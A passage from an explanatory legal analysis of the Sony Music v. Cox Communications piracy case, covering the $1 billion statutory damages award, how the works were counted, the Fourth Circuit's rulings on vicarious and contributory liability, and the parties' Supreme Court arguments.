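Cox objected that the dividends had gone to owners who were not part of the lawsuit, and that much of its business had nothing to do with internet access. O'Grady replied that Cox sold its services in bundles and that its staff had considered customers' whole bills before deciding whether to cut off their service. Cox had also made its size an issue itself when its lawyers opened the trial by telling the jury that it had tens of thousands of employees and owned television stations, newspapers and car businesses.

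For the constitutional argument, both sides relied on *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919). A railway had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, and the Supreme Court upheld a penalty about 113 times as large. The Court held that a statutory penalty can exceed the victim's loss because it also addresses a wrong to the public. Such a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable".

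This test protects defendants much less than the limits on ordinary punitive damages, which courts judge partly by comparing the award with the actual harm. O'Grady held that those limits did not apply because Congress had fixed the range for statutory damages in advance. He thought Cox could have foreseen an award on this scale, because it knew how many infringement notices it was receiving and the statute set the maximum for each work.

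Cox's best precedent was *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), in which another appeals court agreed that $1.6 billion in statutory damages for unwanted telemarketing calls was unconstitutional. O'Grady found that case very different. The calls were made over about a week and did little harm, and the caller had plausibly believed they were legal. The telemarketing law also fixed the damages for each call, while the jury in Cox's case could choose from a wide range.

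Cox warned that the labels' reasoning had no natural limit. It said that, given how much infringement MarkMonitor was detecting, the same approach could make it liable for $1 billion a day, which over a year would roughly equal Ireland's economic output. O'Grady answered that this could not happen because Cox had limited the number of notices it accepted. His answer addressed Cox's example but not the general concern, since another provider might not have such a limit.

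### Counting songs, recordings and albums

Cox initially had more success arguing that the jury had counted too many works. Section 504(c)(1) treats "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work" as one work for statutory damages. A derivative work is based on an earlier one, such as a recording of a composition. A compilation is a collection of existing material, such as an anthology of poems.

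The 10,017 works were 6,734 recordings and 3,283 compositions. Cox said that many of the recordings were performances of compositions on the same list, so the labels were claiming twice for one song. It also said that over 5,000 of the works were parts of albums, which should each count as one work. Cox estimated that counting them separately had added $500 million to the award.

O'Grady ruled against Cox on whether songs from the same album could receive separate damages awards. Several federal appeals courts ask whether each item in a collection has its own economic value. The Second Circuit, in New York, instead looks at how the owner issued the works. It allowed only one award per album when the owners had chosen to sell albums, but in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016) it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners also sold as singles.

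O'Grady followed the 2016 decision. Sony and Warner executives testified that people could buy individual tracks, and Cox's own expert had used the price of individual tracks to calculate the labels' loss.

Cox's strongest precedent was *Xoom v. Imageline* (2003), in which the Fourth Circuit allowed only two awards for two collections containing more than 10,000 pieces of clip art. O'Grady found that case different because the clip art's owner had registered and sued over the collections as a whole, while the labels had sued over individually listed songs.

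O'Grady agreed with Cox that a composition and its recording should share one award. The labels wanted separate awards because a publisher often owns the composition and a record company the recording. They argued that the two owners could each recover damages if they sued separately, so it would be absurd to give them less for suing together. O'Grady doubted that the courts would allow two such lawsuits and thought that few owners would want the expense.

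He reasoned that the statute limits damages by the number of works, regardless of how many people own rights in them. He gave the example of a three-minute "mash-up" with samples from ten recordings of ten compositions. On the labels' reading, someone who copied it, but not willfully, would owe $15,000 to $600,000, compared with $750 to $30,000 for an ordinary song of the same length.

In June 2020 O'Grady therefore told Cox to prepare a list of the overlapping works. He planned to multiply the corrected number of works by the jury's award of $99,830.29 per work. He expected the labels to object that the jury might have chosen a higher rate if it had known there were fewer works, but he rejected this because the statute sets damages per work. The objection was reasonable, since the jury had apparently started with the total. It could have reached $1 billion with 7,782 works by awarding about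 $128,500 for each, which was within the legal range.

In August, Cox Communications (2020) asked the court to remove 2,438 works. Of these, 2,370 were recordings that overlapped with compositions, 67 were works the labels had dropped from a similar lawsuit against the internet provider Charter, and one was a composition the labels had listed twice. Removing them would have left 7,579 works and cut the award by about $243 million, according to the trade news report *Cox Communications* from Music Business Worldwide.

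The labels did not deny that some works overlapped, but argued that Cox should have raised this during the trial, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Confirms $1 Billion Piracy Damages Verdict Against Cox* (2021).

O'Grady agreed with the labels on 12 January 2021. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021), he admitted that he had been wrong to treat the recount as "ministerial", meaning a clerical task that needed no judgment. Cox had compared artists, albums, owners and publication dates and decided how much weight to give each, which raised questions of fact for a jury.

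Cox had raised the overlap in its request for summary judgment, and O'Grady left the question for trial. But Cox presented no testimony at trial about which works overlapped. On the last day, it tried to have Tregillis show slides counting the overlapping works, and O'Grady excluded them because the analysis was not in Tregillis's expert report. Cox also proposed an instruction that would have left the jurors to compare the lists of recordings and compositions themselves. O'Grady refused because the jurors would have had to sort through thousands of titles without guidance.

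Cox complained that the labels' lawyers had helped keep out Tregillis's analysis even though the labels' own expert had already matched the two lists. Automated matching had worked for about 90% of the works, which suggests that the count was easier than the labels claimed, but also that Cox could have prepared a count in time. The court entered judgment for exactly $1 billion on the same day as O'Grady's order.

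On appeal, Cox reduced its claim about overlapping works from 2,370 recordings to 2,235, which it said were undisputed because the labels had challenged only the other 135. At the jury's rate, those 2,235 accounted for about $223 million, so removing them would have reduced the award to about $777 million.

The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in February 2024. The judges held that they had to assess the verdict on the evidence at trial, and that Cox could not supplement that evidence with lists it had made afterwards. The claim about albums failed for the same reason, as neither list in evidence showed which songs had appeared on which album.

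The Fourth Circuit threw out the $1 billion award in the same decision because of the error on vicarious liability. It still addressed how to count the works because it was ordering a new trial on damages, and a ruling for Cox would have automatically excluded the disputed works from that trial. It did not decide whether a composition and its recording, or all the songs on an album, count as one work when the evidence is properly presented to a jury.

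## Why did the Fourth Circuit find that Cox did not profit from piracy?

Cox appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states. Three judges heard the case in March 2022 and decided it on 20 February 2024. In a unanimous opinion by Judge Allison Rushing, they overturned the verdict on vicarious liability and cancelled the $1 billion award, but upheld the verdict on contributory liability.

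Vicarious liability requires both direct profit from the infringement and the ability to supervise the infringer, and Cox argued that the labels had proved neither. The Fourth Circuit decided only the question of profit. To overturn the jury's finding, it had to conclude that no reasonable jury could have found for the labels, even after drawing every reasonable inference in their favour.

### The landlord and the dance hall

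Vicarious liability developed from *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do on the job. Courts extended it to businesses that do not employ the infringer but have similar control and a similar financial stake. They still decide which businesses qualify by using a comparison from *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.* (1963). A landlord who charges a fixed rent and does not supervise the tenant is not liable for the tenant's infringement, because the rent is the same whether or not the tenant infringes. A dance hall owner who hires a band is liable if the band plays songs without permission, because the owner controls the premises and the music brings in customers.

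In *Shapiro*, a store took a percentage of every sale a record seller made, so it earned more each time the seller sold a bootleg.

Later courts accepted a looser link between the infringement and the defendant's income. *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) concerned a flea market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The operator took no commission, but it made money from admission, parking and refreshments. The Ninth Circuit let the lawsuit go ahead because the counterfeits were a "draw" for customers. In 2016 the Third Circuit held a seller of nutritional supplements liable when its distributors advertised the products with photographs they had no right to use. The seller could control the distributors and stood to gain from any extra sales.

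Courts have applied the same reasoning online. The Ninth Circuit found in 2001 that Napster had a direct financial interest in its users' piracy. Napster charged them nothing, but its future revenue depended on having more users, and the growing supply of pirated music attracted them.

In a similar case, *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that the internet company AOL was not vicariously liable for the sharing of copyrighted books on an online forum. AOL gave its subscribers access to the forum and kept copies of the files on its own servers. Access to forums helped AOL sell subscriptions in general, but the copyright owner had no evidence that anyone joined AOL for the pirated books or left after AOL blocked them.

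AOL's position was the closest to Cox's, since both companies charged a subscription. The Fourth Circuit also relied on a 1998 Senate report about the DMCA, which said that a provider does not ordinarily benefit directly from infringement when infringers pay the same flat fee as everyone else. The report made an exception for services whose value lies in giving access to infringing material, a description that fits Napster much better than an ordinary internet provider.

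Rushing concluded from these cases that a plaintiff must prove a causal link between the infringement and a financial benefit to the defendant. The benefit can be small and need not be a share of infringing sales. One way to apply this requirement is to ask whether the defendant's income would fall if the infringement stopped. The department store would lose its commission on bootlegs and the swap meet would lose visitors, but the landlord would collect the same rent.

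### Fees from customers whom Cox kept

Judge O'Grady had upheld the vicarious liability verdict on the ground that Cox kept infringers connected to keep collecting their monthly fees. He relied on emails such as the one about the customer who paid $317.63 a month. According to Cox Communications' *Brief in Opposition* (2024), a later Supreme Court filing, he found that the emails showed a sufficient causal connection, "no matter how small" the benefit.

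The Fourth Circuit accepted that Cox's staff had considered customers' bills, but did not think this proved that Cox profited from piracy. Subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, so Cox would have received the same money if all of them had stopped infringing. Any internet provider loses money when it cancels subscriptions, which shows only that it profits from selling internet access.

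O'Grady in effect asked what Cox would lose if it disconnected an infringer, while the Fourth Circuit asked what Cox would lose if the infringer remained a customer but stopped infringing. The Fourth Circuit's question fits the earlier cases better. A landlord who refuses to evict an infringing tenant may well want to keep the rent, but has no financial interest in the infringement itself, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025) argues. Under O'Grady's approach, even that landlord would meet the profit requirement.

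The emails still hurt Cox on contributory liability, which does not depend on profit.

### Piracy as an attraction

The labels also argued on appeal that piracy drew customers to Cox, just as counterfeit records had drawn customers to the swap meet. They cited evidence that file sharing made up about 13% of Cox's traffic and that over 99% of that file sharing was infringing.

The Fourth Circuit replied that the amount of piracy did not show why people had subscribed. Cox's subscribers needed internet access for many parts of modern life, whether or not they could infringe. The labels had not identified any infringing subscriber who bought internet access because it made piracy possible. They also had not shown that anyone chose Cox over a competitor because they knew or expected Cox to be lenient about infringement.

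Customers' choice of Cox over a competitor matters because people can pirate music over any provider's network. Two federal trial courts had already rejected vicarious liability claims against the internet providers Grande, in 2018, and Bright House, in 2020. Pirated music was available all over the internet, and nothing specific to either company's service attracted people who wanted it.

Cox also said that its network had half the average amount of infringing traffic and that its anti-piracy programme was much more aggressive than those of other providers. If so, customers looking for a provider that tolerated piracy had better choices than Cox. The Fourth Circuit did not rely on these claims, because the labels had to prove that piracy attracted customers.

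Internet providers can therefore still be vicariously liable under the ruling. A provider could be at risk if it advertised its tolerance of piracy, or if its customers said in a survey that they had joined because of that tolerance. The labels had no such evidence about Cox.

### Higher bills for heavily reported customers

The labels' remaining theory was that subscribers paid Cox extra to be able to infringe. Cox charged more for higher tiers of service, and file sharing uses a lot of bandwidth. Cox had also advertised its speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. In the labels' comparison of bills, residential subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices from 2012 to 2014 paid more per month, on average, than those with only one or two.

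This comparison came closest to showing that piracy earned Cox extra money, but it did not show why customers with many infringement notices paid more. The Fourth Circuit noted that people also buy fast connections to stream films and music lawfully, play video games, or serve a large household. A large household is also more likely to include someone who shares music, so bills and infringement notices could rise together even if nobody paid more in order to pirate. The labels' own expert did not claim to know why any customer had bought a higher tier.

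The judges concluded that the labels had no evidence from which a reasonable jury could connect piracy to extra income for Cox. This defeated the vicarious liability claim, so the judges did not decide whether Cox had the right and ability to supervise its users.

That issue could have gone either way. Cox said it could not monitor what customers did online or block particular sites, but its terms of service allowed it to suspend or close infringers' accounts. In Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024), the labels said that Cox had disputed the point only for its business customers and given it up for the other 95% of subscribers.

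### The end of the $1 billion award

After the ruling, Cox was still liable for contributory infringement of the same 10,017 works through the same conduct, and the statutory maximum was the same as for vicarious infringement. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless cancelled the whole $1 billion award. The jurors had answered separate questions about vicarious and contributory liability but had set one amount of damages for both, so the judges could not subtract the part for vicarious liability.

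In this situation the Fourth Circuit orders a new trial on damages unless it is reasonably certain that the mistaken finding did not significantly influence the jury. It could not be certain here, because the jury had a very wide range to choose from and O'Grady had told jurors to consider, among other things, the profits Cox earned because of the infringement. Without the mistaken finding that Cox profited directly from piracy, they might have chosen a lower figure.

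Cox also wanted the judges to throw out the contributory verdict, arguing that the two kinds of liability were intertwined. The judges saw little reason to think that a mistake about Cox's profits had affected the jury's view of whether Cox contributed to the infringement. The new trial would therefore decide only how much Cox owed.

The finding of willfulness also survived, because Cox had not challenged the jury instruction on it before the three-judge panel. The Fourth Circuit had approved an identical instruction in BMG's earlier case. A new jury could therefore have chosen from the same range of damages as the first. Cox later warned that the new trial could cost it up to $1.5 billion, 50% more than the award the court had thrown out.

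A lower award was more likely, and Complete Music Update's *The majors also want the US Supreme Court to intervene* (2024), a music industry news report, described this as the general assumption. The labels would have had to argue for punishment and deterrence without the finding that Cox had profited directly from the piracy. But the Fourth Circuit had not capped the award below the statutory maximum.

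The labels thus lost the $1 billion in February 2024, two years before the Supreme Court ruled on the case. That November, Bloomberg Law's *Dueling DMCA Petitions Offer Justices Wildly Divergent Options* (2024) described the verdict as "wiped out". The remaining question for the Supreme Court was whether Cox was liable at all.

### The labels' petition to the Supreme Court

The Fourth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 19 March 2024, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc* (2024). Both sides then petitioned the Supreme Court, Cox over the ruling on contributory liability and the labels, in No. 24-181, over vicarious liability.

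The labels filed their petition on 16 August 2024. A win could have revived the original award, because the error on vicarious liability was the only reason for the new damages trial. The labels would still have needed to defend the jury's finding that Cox could supervise its users.

The labels asked whether a defendant profits enough if it "expects commercial gain from the enterprise in which infringement occurs" (SCOTUSblog, *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*, 2025). Under this rule, Cox's ordinary subscription income would have been enough, and the labels would not have had to prove that piracy increased it.

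The labels argued that courts had followed this rule since the dance hall cases of the early twentieth century. Nightclub and restaurant owners had been liable for the songs their bands played even when customers paid no cover charge. The labels also cited *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917), in which a hotel hired an orchestra for its restaurant. The hotel said the performance was not for profit because diners paid only for their meals, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

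Cox replied that *Herbert* was about direct infringement and that it interpreted the words "for profit" in a copyright statute that Congress had since repealed. In any case, the hotel had hired the orchestra to attract diners, just as dance halls hired bands to attract dancers. Both cases therefore fitted the Fourth Circuit's rule, because the music attracted paying customers.

The labels had a better argument from *Fonovisa*. The swap meet's operator had told the Ninth Circuit that it charged vendors the same rent whether or not they sold anything. Cox's argument about flat fees is very similar, and the operator lost. Sony Music Entertainment added that the Ninth Circuit had cited no evidence that people visited the market for the pirated records. On this reading, it was enough that some visitors bought them and that the operator made money from attendance.

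The Ninth Circuit had no evidence to cite in *Fonovisa* because the case had not reached trial. It was deciding only whether the complaint described a valid claim, and the complaint alleged that customers came to buy counterfeit recordings at "bargain basement prices". The labels suing Cox had already had a twelve-day trial in which to prove that infringement attracted its customers. *Fonovisa* shows that parking and admission fees can count as profit from infringement if the infringement attracts the people who pay them, but not that a plaintiff can win without proving the attraction.

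The two sides disagreed less about the word "directly" than their arguments suggested. The labels quoted *Nimmer on Copyright*, a standard reference work, which explains that a direct financial interest, as the Ninth Circuit understands it, can include a possible indirect benefit. Cox agreed that a defendant need not take a cut of the infringing sales, and that it was enough for the infringement to attract customers. They disagreed about cases like Cox's, in which the plaintiff cannot show that infringement attracted anyone.

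Cox's main objection to the labels' rule was that the profit requirement would exclude almost nobody, because every commercial business expects to profit from its operations. Under that rule, an internet provider would have a financial interest in everything its customers did. Because vicarious liability does not require knowledge, the provider could owe damages for infringement that nobody had reported to it.

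Cox also said that the labels had misapplied the dance hall comparison, because its subscribers were like the customers who pay to dance, not the band that the owner hires. The Department of Justice gave a similar example, saying that even if a dance hall is liable for the songs its band plays, it is not necessarily liable when customers record the performance on their phones.

The labels answered that the DMCA's safe harbour already protected internet providers, however broadly courts defined profit, and that Cox had lost this protection through its own conduct. Six organisations representing copyright owners supported the labels and predicted that the Fourth Circuit's ruling would start a "race to the bottom" in fighting piracy, according to Complete Music Update's *Music groups ask US Supreme Court to stop “race to the bottom”* (2024).

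The safe harbour was a reasonable answer to Cox's fears about internet providers, but it does not cover ordinary businesses such as shops and landlords. For them, the main limit on the labels' rule would have been the requirement that a defendant be able to supervise the infringer.

In November 2024 the Supreme Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it. In a brief filed in May 2025, the government advised the justices to hear Cox's petition and reject the labels'. It considered the vicarious liability ruling correct and saw no conflict among the appeals courts, which had all applied the same requirement to different facts. *Sony Fights Feds' 'Bewildering' Support Of Cox's High Court Bid* (Lidgett, 2025) reported that the labels called the government's support for Cox "bewildering" and said that only the vicarious liability ruling deserved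 review.

The Supreme Court followed the government's advice on 30 June 2025 and declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision on vicarious liability, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Will Review Cox Communications’ Petition on Infringement Liability for ISPs* (2025). That decision therefore stood, and the labels could now recover damages from Cox only for contributory infringement. Because the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the Fourth Circuit was right, other appeals courts remained free to take a broader view of profit.

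## Why did the Fourth Circuit uphold liability for contributing to infringement?

Contributory liability requires knowledge of the infringement and a contribution to it. Judge O'Grady ruled before the trial that Cox knew, and the jury found that Cox materially contributed. The jury question also mentioned inducement, but only material contribution was at issue on appeal. The Fourth Circuit upheld both findings in February 2024, in the same opinion that cleared Cox of vicarious liability. The Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit on contributory liability two years later.

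### When knowledge counts as intent

The Fourth Circuit took its standard from its 2018 ruling in BMG's lawsuit against Cox. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court had described contributory infringement as intentionally encouraging someone to infringe, but Cox's terms of service prohibited piracy. The Fourth Circuit found the necessary intent by applying an old rule of tort law, which treats people as intending a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow.

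This rule explains why a company that sells a product with no use except infringement can be liable even if it never encourages anyone to infringe, because it knows that every buyer will infringe. The Fourth Circuit reasoned in 2018 that a company selling an ordinary product can be liable for the same reason if it knows that a particular buyer will use the product to infringe.

The Fourth Circuit relied on a patent case, *Henry v. A.B. Dick Co.* (1912). A.B. Dick sold a patented duplicating machine on condition that buyers use only its own ink. The defendants sold other ink to a customer they expected to use it in the machine. The Supreme Court held them liable, even though ink has many lawful uses. The Court overruled the decision in 1917 on the separate ground that a patent did not entitle its owner to impose such a condition.

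The Fourth Circuit extended this reasoning to subscriptions. An internet provider intends infringement if it continues to serve particular subscribers knowing that they are substantially certain to use the service to infringe. Knowing that piracy is common on the network is not enough. If Cox's data showed that some subscribers shared BMG's songs, but not which subscribers, Cox would know only that any given customer might infringe, and it would have no particular account to act against.

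The judges also stated the requirement more simply in 2018, as knowledge of specific instances of infringement or willful blindness to them. But an infringement notice describes only what a subscriber has already done, which is different from knowing what the subscriber will do next.

### The argument that Cox made too late

Cox relied on this difference in its appeal. It argued that notices of past infringement did not prove that the same subscriber was substantially certain to infringe again, and that O'Grady should therefore have left the question of knowledge to the jury.

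The Fourth Circuit seemed to think this could have been a good argument. It called a subscriber's future infringement "a predictive question" and described evidence on both sides. Past infringement was relevant, and so were emails implying that Cox kept serving some customers it expected to infringe again. Cox's data on how well each step of its procedure reduced infringement was evidence in its favour. A jury could have used this evidence to decide what Cox knew about customers with three or more notices.

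What a jury would have decided is unclear. Jurors who believed Cox's figures on the success of its warnings could have doubted that a typical customer was substantially certain to keep infringing. But continued infringement becomes safer to predict as notices accumulate, and at least one Cox employee had predicted it in writing about a customer the company kept. The judges also suggested that distributing a song downloaded earlier would count as infringing again. File-sharing software can distribute such songs whenever it is running.

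Cox lost the point because it had not made this argument to O'Grady. When it opposed summary judgment on knowledge, it criticised only the notices. It said they lacked information and were too vague to identify particular works and users, and that the labels needed more evidence that the infringements had happened. Cox did not mention the "substantially certain" standard, although the Fourth Circuit had adopted it about eighteen months earlier. The labels and O'Grady also seem to have assumed that knowledge of past infringement was enough.

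Appeals courts normally refuse to consider arguments that a party did not make in the trial court, partly because the trial judge had no chance to rule on them. They can make an exception for a fundamental error, but Cox did not ask for one. It insisted instead that it had raised the argument in its earlier brief. The judges read the pages it cited, did not find the argument there, and held that Cox had forfeited it.

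The forfeiture affected only Cox. The Fourth Circuit had not held that notices of past infringement prove knowledge of future infringement, so another provider could still argue that they do not. The law firm Wiley, which had filed a brief supporting Cox for three telecommunications trade associations, made this point in *Fourth Circuit Opens Door to Future ISP Defenses in Vacating $1 Billion* (2024). In *Vacating a Billion-Dollar Damages Award, the Fourth Circuit Clarifies the Applicable Standards*, Marks and Blankman (2024) thought the judges had some sympathy for Cox's legal position but ruled against Cox because of how it had handled the case.

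Goldman, in *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements*, also thought another provider might take up the argument. He considered the standard particularly awkward for companies that sell internet access. A website that stores a pirated song can prevent further infringement by removing it, but an access provider has to use unverified notices to estimate whether a customer will infringe again.

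The law professor Alfred Yen raised the argument again when he supported Cox in the Supreme Court, comparing it to railways and power companies, which know that their services will eventually injure someone but do not intend the injury. In their brief opposing Cox's petition, the labels replied that Cox had forfeited the point and that the comparison failed because Cox had traced the infringement to specific customers, while a railway does not know whom it will injure.

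### The video recorder and the hammer

On material contribution, O'Grady had reasoned that Cox's service was indispensable to every act of file sharing on its network. The jury could also find that Cox provided the service while knowing about infringement on specific accounts. Goldman disliked the idea that a service contributes to infringement just because the infringement could not have happened without it. Electricity is indispensable to file sharing too, but O'Grady's reasoning also required knowledge of specific infringement, which an electricity company would not ordinarily have.

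One of Cox's two main arguments against the jury's finding was that internet access has substantial lawful uses and that Cox had not designed its service to promote infringement. The Fourth Circuit had rejected this argument in 2018. In its view, the Betamax case prevents courts from inferring bad intent merely because people can misuse a product, but a seller can still be liable if other evidence shows intent. Cox warned that businesses would be automatically liable whenever they knew a few customers misused a product. The judges called this concern misplaced because liability depended on intent, which general knowledge of misuse does not establish.

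Cox also argued that it could be liable only if its conduct was as culpable as aiding and abetting, and that failing to prevent infringement did not qualify. The judges accepted that failing to prevent infringement is not enough without other evidence of intent, as the Supreme Court had written in *Grokster*. But they thought that supplying a product to someone while knowing that the person will use it to infringe is culpable.

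The court gave two examples. A company can innocently lease out a video recorder, but it can be liable if it knows that the customer is substantially certain to use the machine for infringement. Lending a friend a hammer is also innocent, but it is a crime if the lender knows that the friend will use it to break into a credit union's cash machine.

In both examples, an ordinary act becomes culpable because of what the supplier knows. The video recorder example also helps explain why the judges did not regard Cox as merely passive. In the 2018 version, a company that leases recorders learns that certain customers use them to infringe and then renews those customers' leases. Cox likewise chose to keep providing monthly service.

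The examples depend on knowing what the customer *will* do, and neither O'Grady nor the jury had made a finding about that. The Fourth Circuit relied on evidence from which a jury could have inferred that Cox expected the infringement to continue. Cox's forfeiture was therefore especially damaging, because it also weakened the company's best answer to the examples.

### Why the judges deferred to the jury

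The judges reviewed material contribution under the same test they used for vicarious liability, asking whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. They could not reweigh the evidence or decide which witnesses to believe, since only the jurors had heard the witnesses in person.

The Fourth Circuit found enough evidence in the trial record to support the verdict on contributory infringement. The judges pointed to evidence that Cox had kept serving known infringers for the revenue, even though it believed they would keep infringing. They also cited Cox's increasingly lenient procedure for handling infringers and internal emails that the jury could reasonably have read as showing contempt for copyright law. The judges acknowledged Cox's evidence of its anti-piracy efforts and their claimed success, but held that the jury was entitled to find it unconvincing.

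There was evidence on both sides about whether Cox materially contributed to the infringement, and an appeals court defers to the jury in that situation. The vicarious liability claim was different because the labels lacked evidence on an essential point.

This deference covers only the facts. Appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves, including whether knowingly continuing to provide an ordinary service can amount to material contribution. But the three judges had little freedom here either, because the 2018 ruling had largely answered the question, and a Fourth Circuit panel normally has to follow earlier panels.

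Cox asked the full Fourth Circuit to rehear the case. Frontier, another internet provider, supported the request and said the ruling "drives a wrecking ball" through the usual limits of secondary liability, according to Mealey's *ISP Asks 4th Circuit To Rehear 'Exceptionally Important' Secondary Liability Suit* (2024). The court's order of 19 March 2024 records that no judge asked for a vote on the request.

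### Is internet access like the hammer?

The hammer example came from a real burglary in Los Angeles, described in *USA v. Clinton Thompson, III* (2013). Two burglars were targeting a credit union's cash machine when the manager and the police arrived. The manager and police saw nothing wrong from outside and left. The burglars then met two accomplices, Thompson and Dawson, at a nearby Denny's. Thompson brought a thermal lance, which cuts metal with extreme heat, and Dawson brought a hammer. Several hours later, the burglars went back in with the lance.

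The Ninth Circuit (2013) upheld the accomplices' convictions for aiding and abetting bank larceny. They would have given substantial help even if they had gone home after delivering the tools.

The strongest criticism of the comparison in 2024 came from four internet providers, Altice USA, Frontier, Lumen and Verizon, in a brief supporting Cox's petition to the Supreme Court (Altice USA, 2024). Altice, Frontier and Verizon were facing similar lawsuits. The providers pointed out that the man with the hammer had brought it to a meeting for use in a particular crime. By their account, he also took part in 45 phone calls with the leader of the conspiracy that evening. Cox, by contrast, had sold its customers the same service it offered to the public.

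The providers argued that supplying a routine service ordinarily counts as aiding and abetting only if it is done in an unusual way or in unusual circumstances. In a 1942 California case, telephone companies were not responsible for helping bookmakers who received racing information over their lines. But in another case, a woman was liable because she spent years helping to launder the proceeds of her partner's burglaries, including gold melted into ingots in her garage. Courts also require more substantial help when the wrong is less serious. Shouting encouragement to an attacker can be enough for liability in an assault case, but sharing a song causes only financial harm.

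Their most important precedent was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies aided terrorism by knowingly failing to stop the Islamic State from using their platforms. The Court explained that communication services had no general duty to cut off customers they knew were using the service for wrongdoing. Cox had told the Fourth Circuit about *Twitter* nine months before the decision, but the judges did not mention it. The omission is serious because the judges compared Cox's conduct to aiding and abetting and cited only a single burglary to support the comparison.

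The labels' best defence was that Cox knew much more about the wrongdoers than Twitter did. The plaintiffs in *Twitter* had not alleged that the terrorists used the platforms to carry out the attack, or that its ringleader had ever used them. Cox had received notices about particular accounts and kept serving them. The labels argued that strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of assistance, and vice versa. They also said Cox had not been passive, because it had loosened its procedure and repeatedly chosen revenue over enforcement. In October 2024, the Fifth Circuit accepted similar reasoning in a case against Grande, a Texas provider with a policy of never terminating customers for infringement.

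This defence is more convincing about knowledge than about assistance. Cox gave infringing customers the same service as everyone else, and its lenient procedure let them keep it. The leased video recorder is therefore a better comparison than the hammer, since it also involves an ordinary service on ordinary terms. But the Fourth Circuit invented that example in 2018 to illustrate its rule, so it does not show that other courts had accepted the rule. The ink case supports the rule better, although the defendants there made a new sale with the infringing use in mind.

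Disconnecting someone from the internet also affects more people than taking back a video recorder, because others often share the connection. The American Library Association (2024) and four other organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned in March 2024 that providers would cut off more customers with less justification. More than 75 million people in the United States had access to only one broadband provider, so many who lost service would have no good alternative.

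These consequences are a reason to doubt that the rule is wise, but they do not show that Cox gave infringers no culpable help. The safe harbour also reduces the danger, because qualifying providers have to disconnect repeat infringers only in "appropriate circumstances".

Shared connections are a more direct problem for the court's reasoning. The judges wrote that Cox had traced infringement to "specific users", but Cox could trace it only to accounts. In an earlier file-sharing case, copyright owners themselves estimated that 30% of the account holders they identified were not the infringers. The difference between an account and a user may matter little when the account holder lives alone. But when the account belongs to a university or a regional internet provider, Cox might know that someone on the connection would infringe again without knowing who. That situation is much closer to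 Yen's railway example than to lending a friend a hammer.

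## What did each side argue before the Supreme Court?

Cox asked the Supreme Court in August 2024 to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling on contributory liability. It argued that the appeals courts had "split three ways" over how to apply *Grokster* to online service providers. On 30 June 2025, the justices agreed to hear the case and refused the labels' petition on vicarious liability.

Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* reproduces the two questions Cox raised. The first was whether a provider materially contributes to infringement merely by not closing accounts that it knows people are using to infringe. The second was whether a provider acts willfully if it knows that its subscribers are breaking the law but does not know that its own conduct is illegal. The first question determined whether Cox owed the labels anything, and the second affected how much,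 because willfulness raises the maximum damages.

### Cox's argument

Cox argued that a company is contributorily liable only if it acts with the purpose of promoting infringement. It took this rule from *Grokster* and said it had not acted like the software companies in that case, because it sold internet access to everyone on the same terms. It argued that neither knowing what some customers had done nor failing to disconnect them made it their accomplice.

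At oral argument, Cox's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, said the Fourth Circuit had held Cox liable because the company "did not kick enough accused infringers off the Internet", according to the official transcript, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2025). He relied heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh* and said Cox had a stronger defence than Twitter, because Twitter could see the posts on its own servers while Cox could not see what its customers were doing.

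Cox also warned in its opening brief that the Fourth Circuit's rule would lead to "mass" evictions from the internet, according to Law360's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2025). A provider that might owe $150,000 per work would have a strong incentive to disconnect customers as soon as they were accused of infringement, along with everyone who shared their connections.

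Cox's brief listed the 49 accounts with more than 100 infringement notices each to show who would lose service first. Fifteen belonged to regional internet providers, ten to universities, nine to hotels and only one to a single-family home.

The labels replied that Cox had never put this list into evidence. They cited trial testimony that 95% of the 57,000 subscribers in the lawsuit were residential customers. Both descriptions can be accurate, because 49 accounts are less than 0.1% of 57,000. The list suggests that heavily shared connections attract the most notices, but not that they were typical of the subscribers in the case.

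### The labels' argument

The labels agreed that a company is not liable just because it sells a service that some unknown customers will misuse. But they argued that a company is liable if it keeps supplying a particular customer it knows is infringing and expects to infringe again.

The labels cited the 1912 ink case, *Henry v. A.B. Dick*, and a trademark case, *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), in support of this rule. In *Inwood*, the Supreme Court wrote that a manufacturer can be liable if it continues to supply its product to someone it knows is infringing a trademark. Cox had compared itself to a landlord, and the labels answered with *Deutsch v. Arnold* (1938), where the appeals court indicated that a landlord would be liable if it knew when it signed the lease that the tenant planned to infringe.

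The labels defended the Fourth Circuit's "substantially certain" standard for intent by citing the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American common law. They did not think this standard required them to prove that Cox wanted anyone to infringe.

The trial record was the strongest part of Sony Music Entertainment's case. When an employee described one customer as a habitual abuser, Jason Zabek, the head of Cox's abuse team, replied, "It is fine. We need the customers." In another email, he told staff to reactivate terminated customers because "we want to hold on to every subscriber we can". Sony also quoted an executive who asked Zabek to stop sending emails that cursed the law. The executive apologised for being "Paranoid Panda" but pointed out that the emails would look bad in court.

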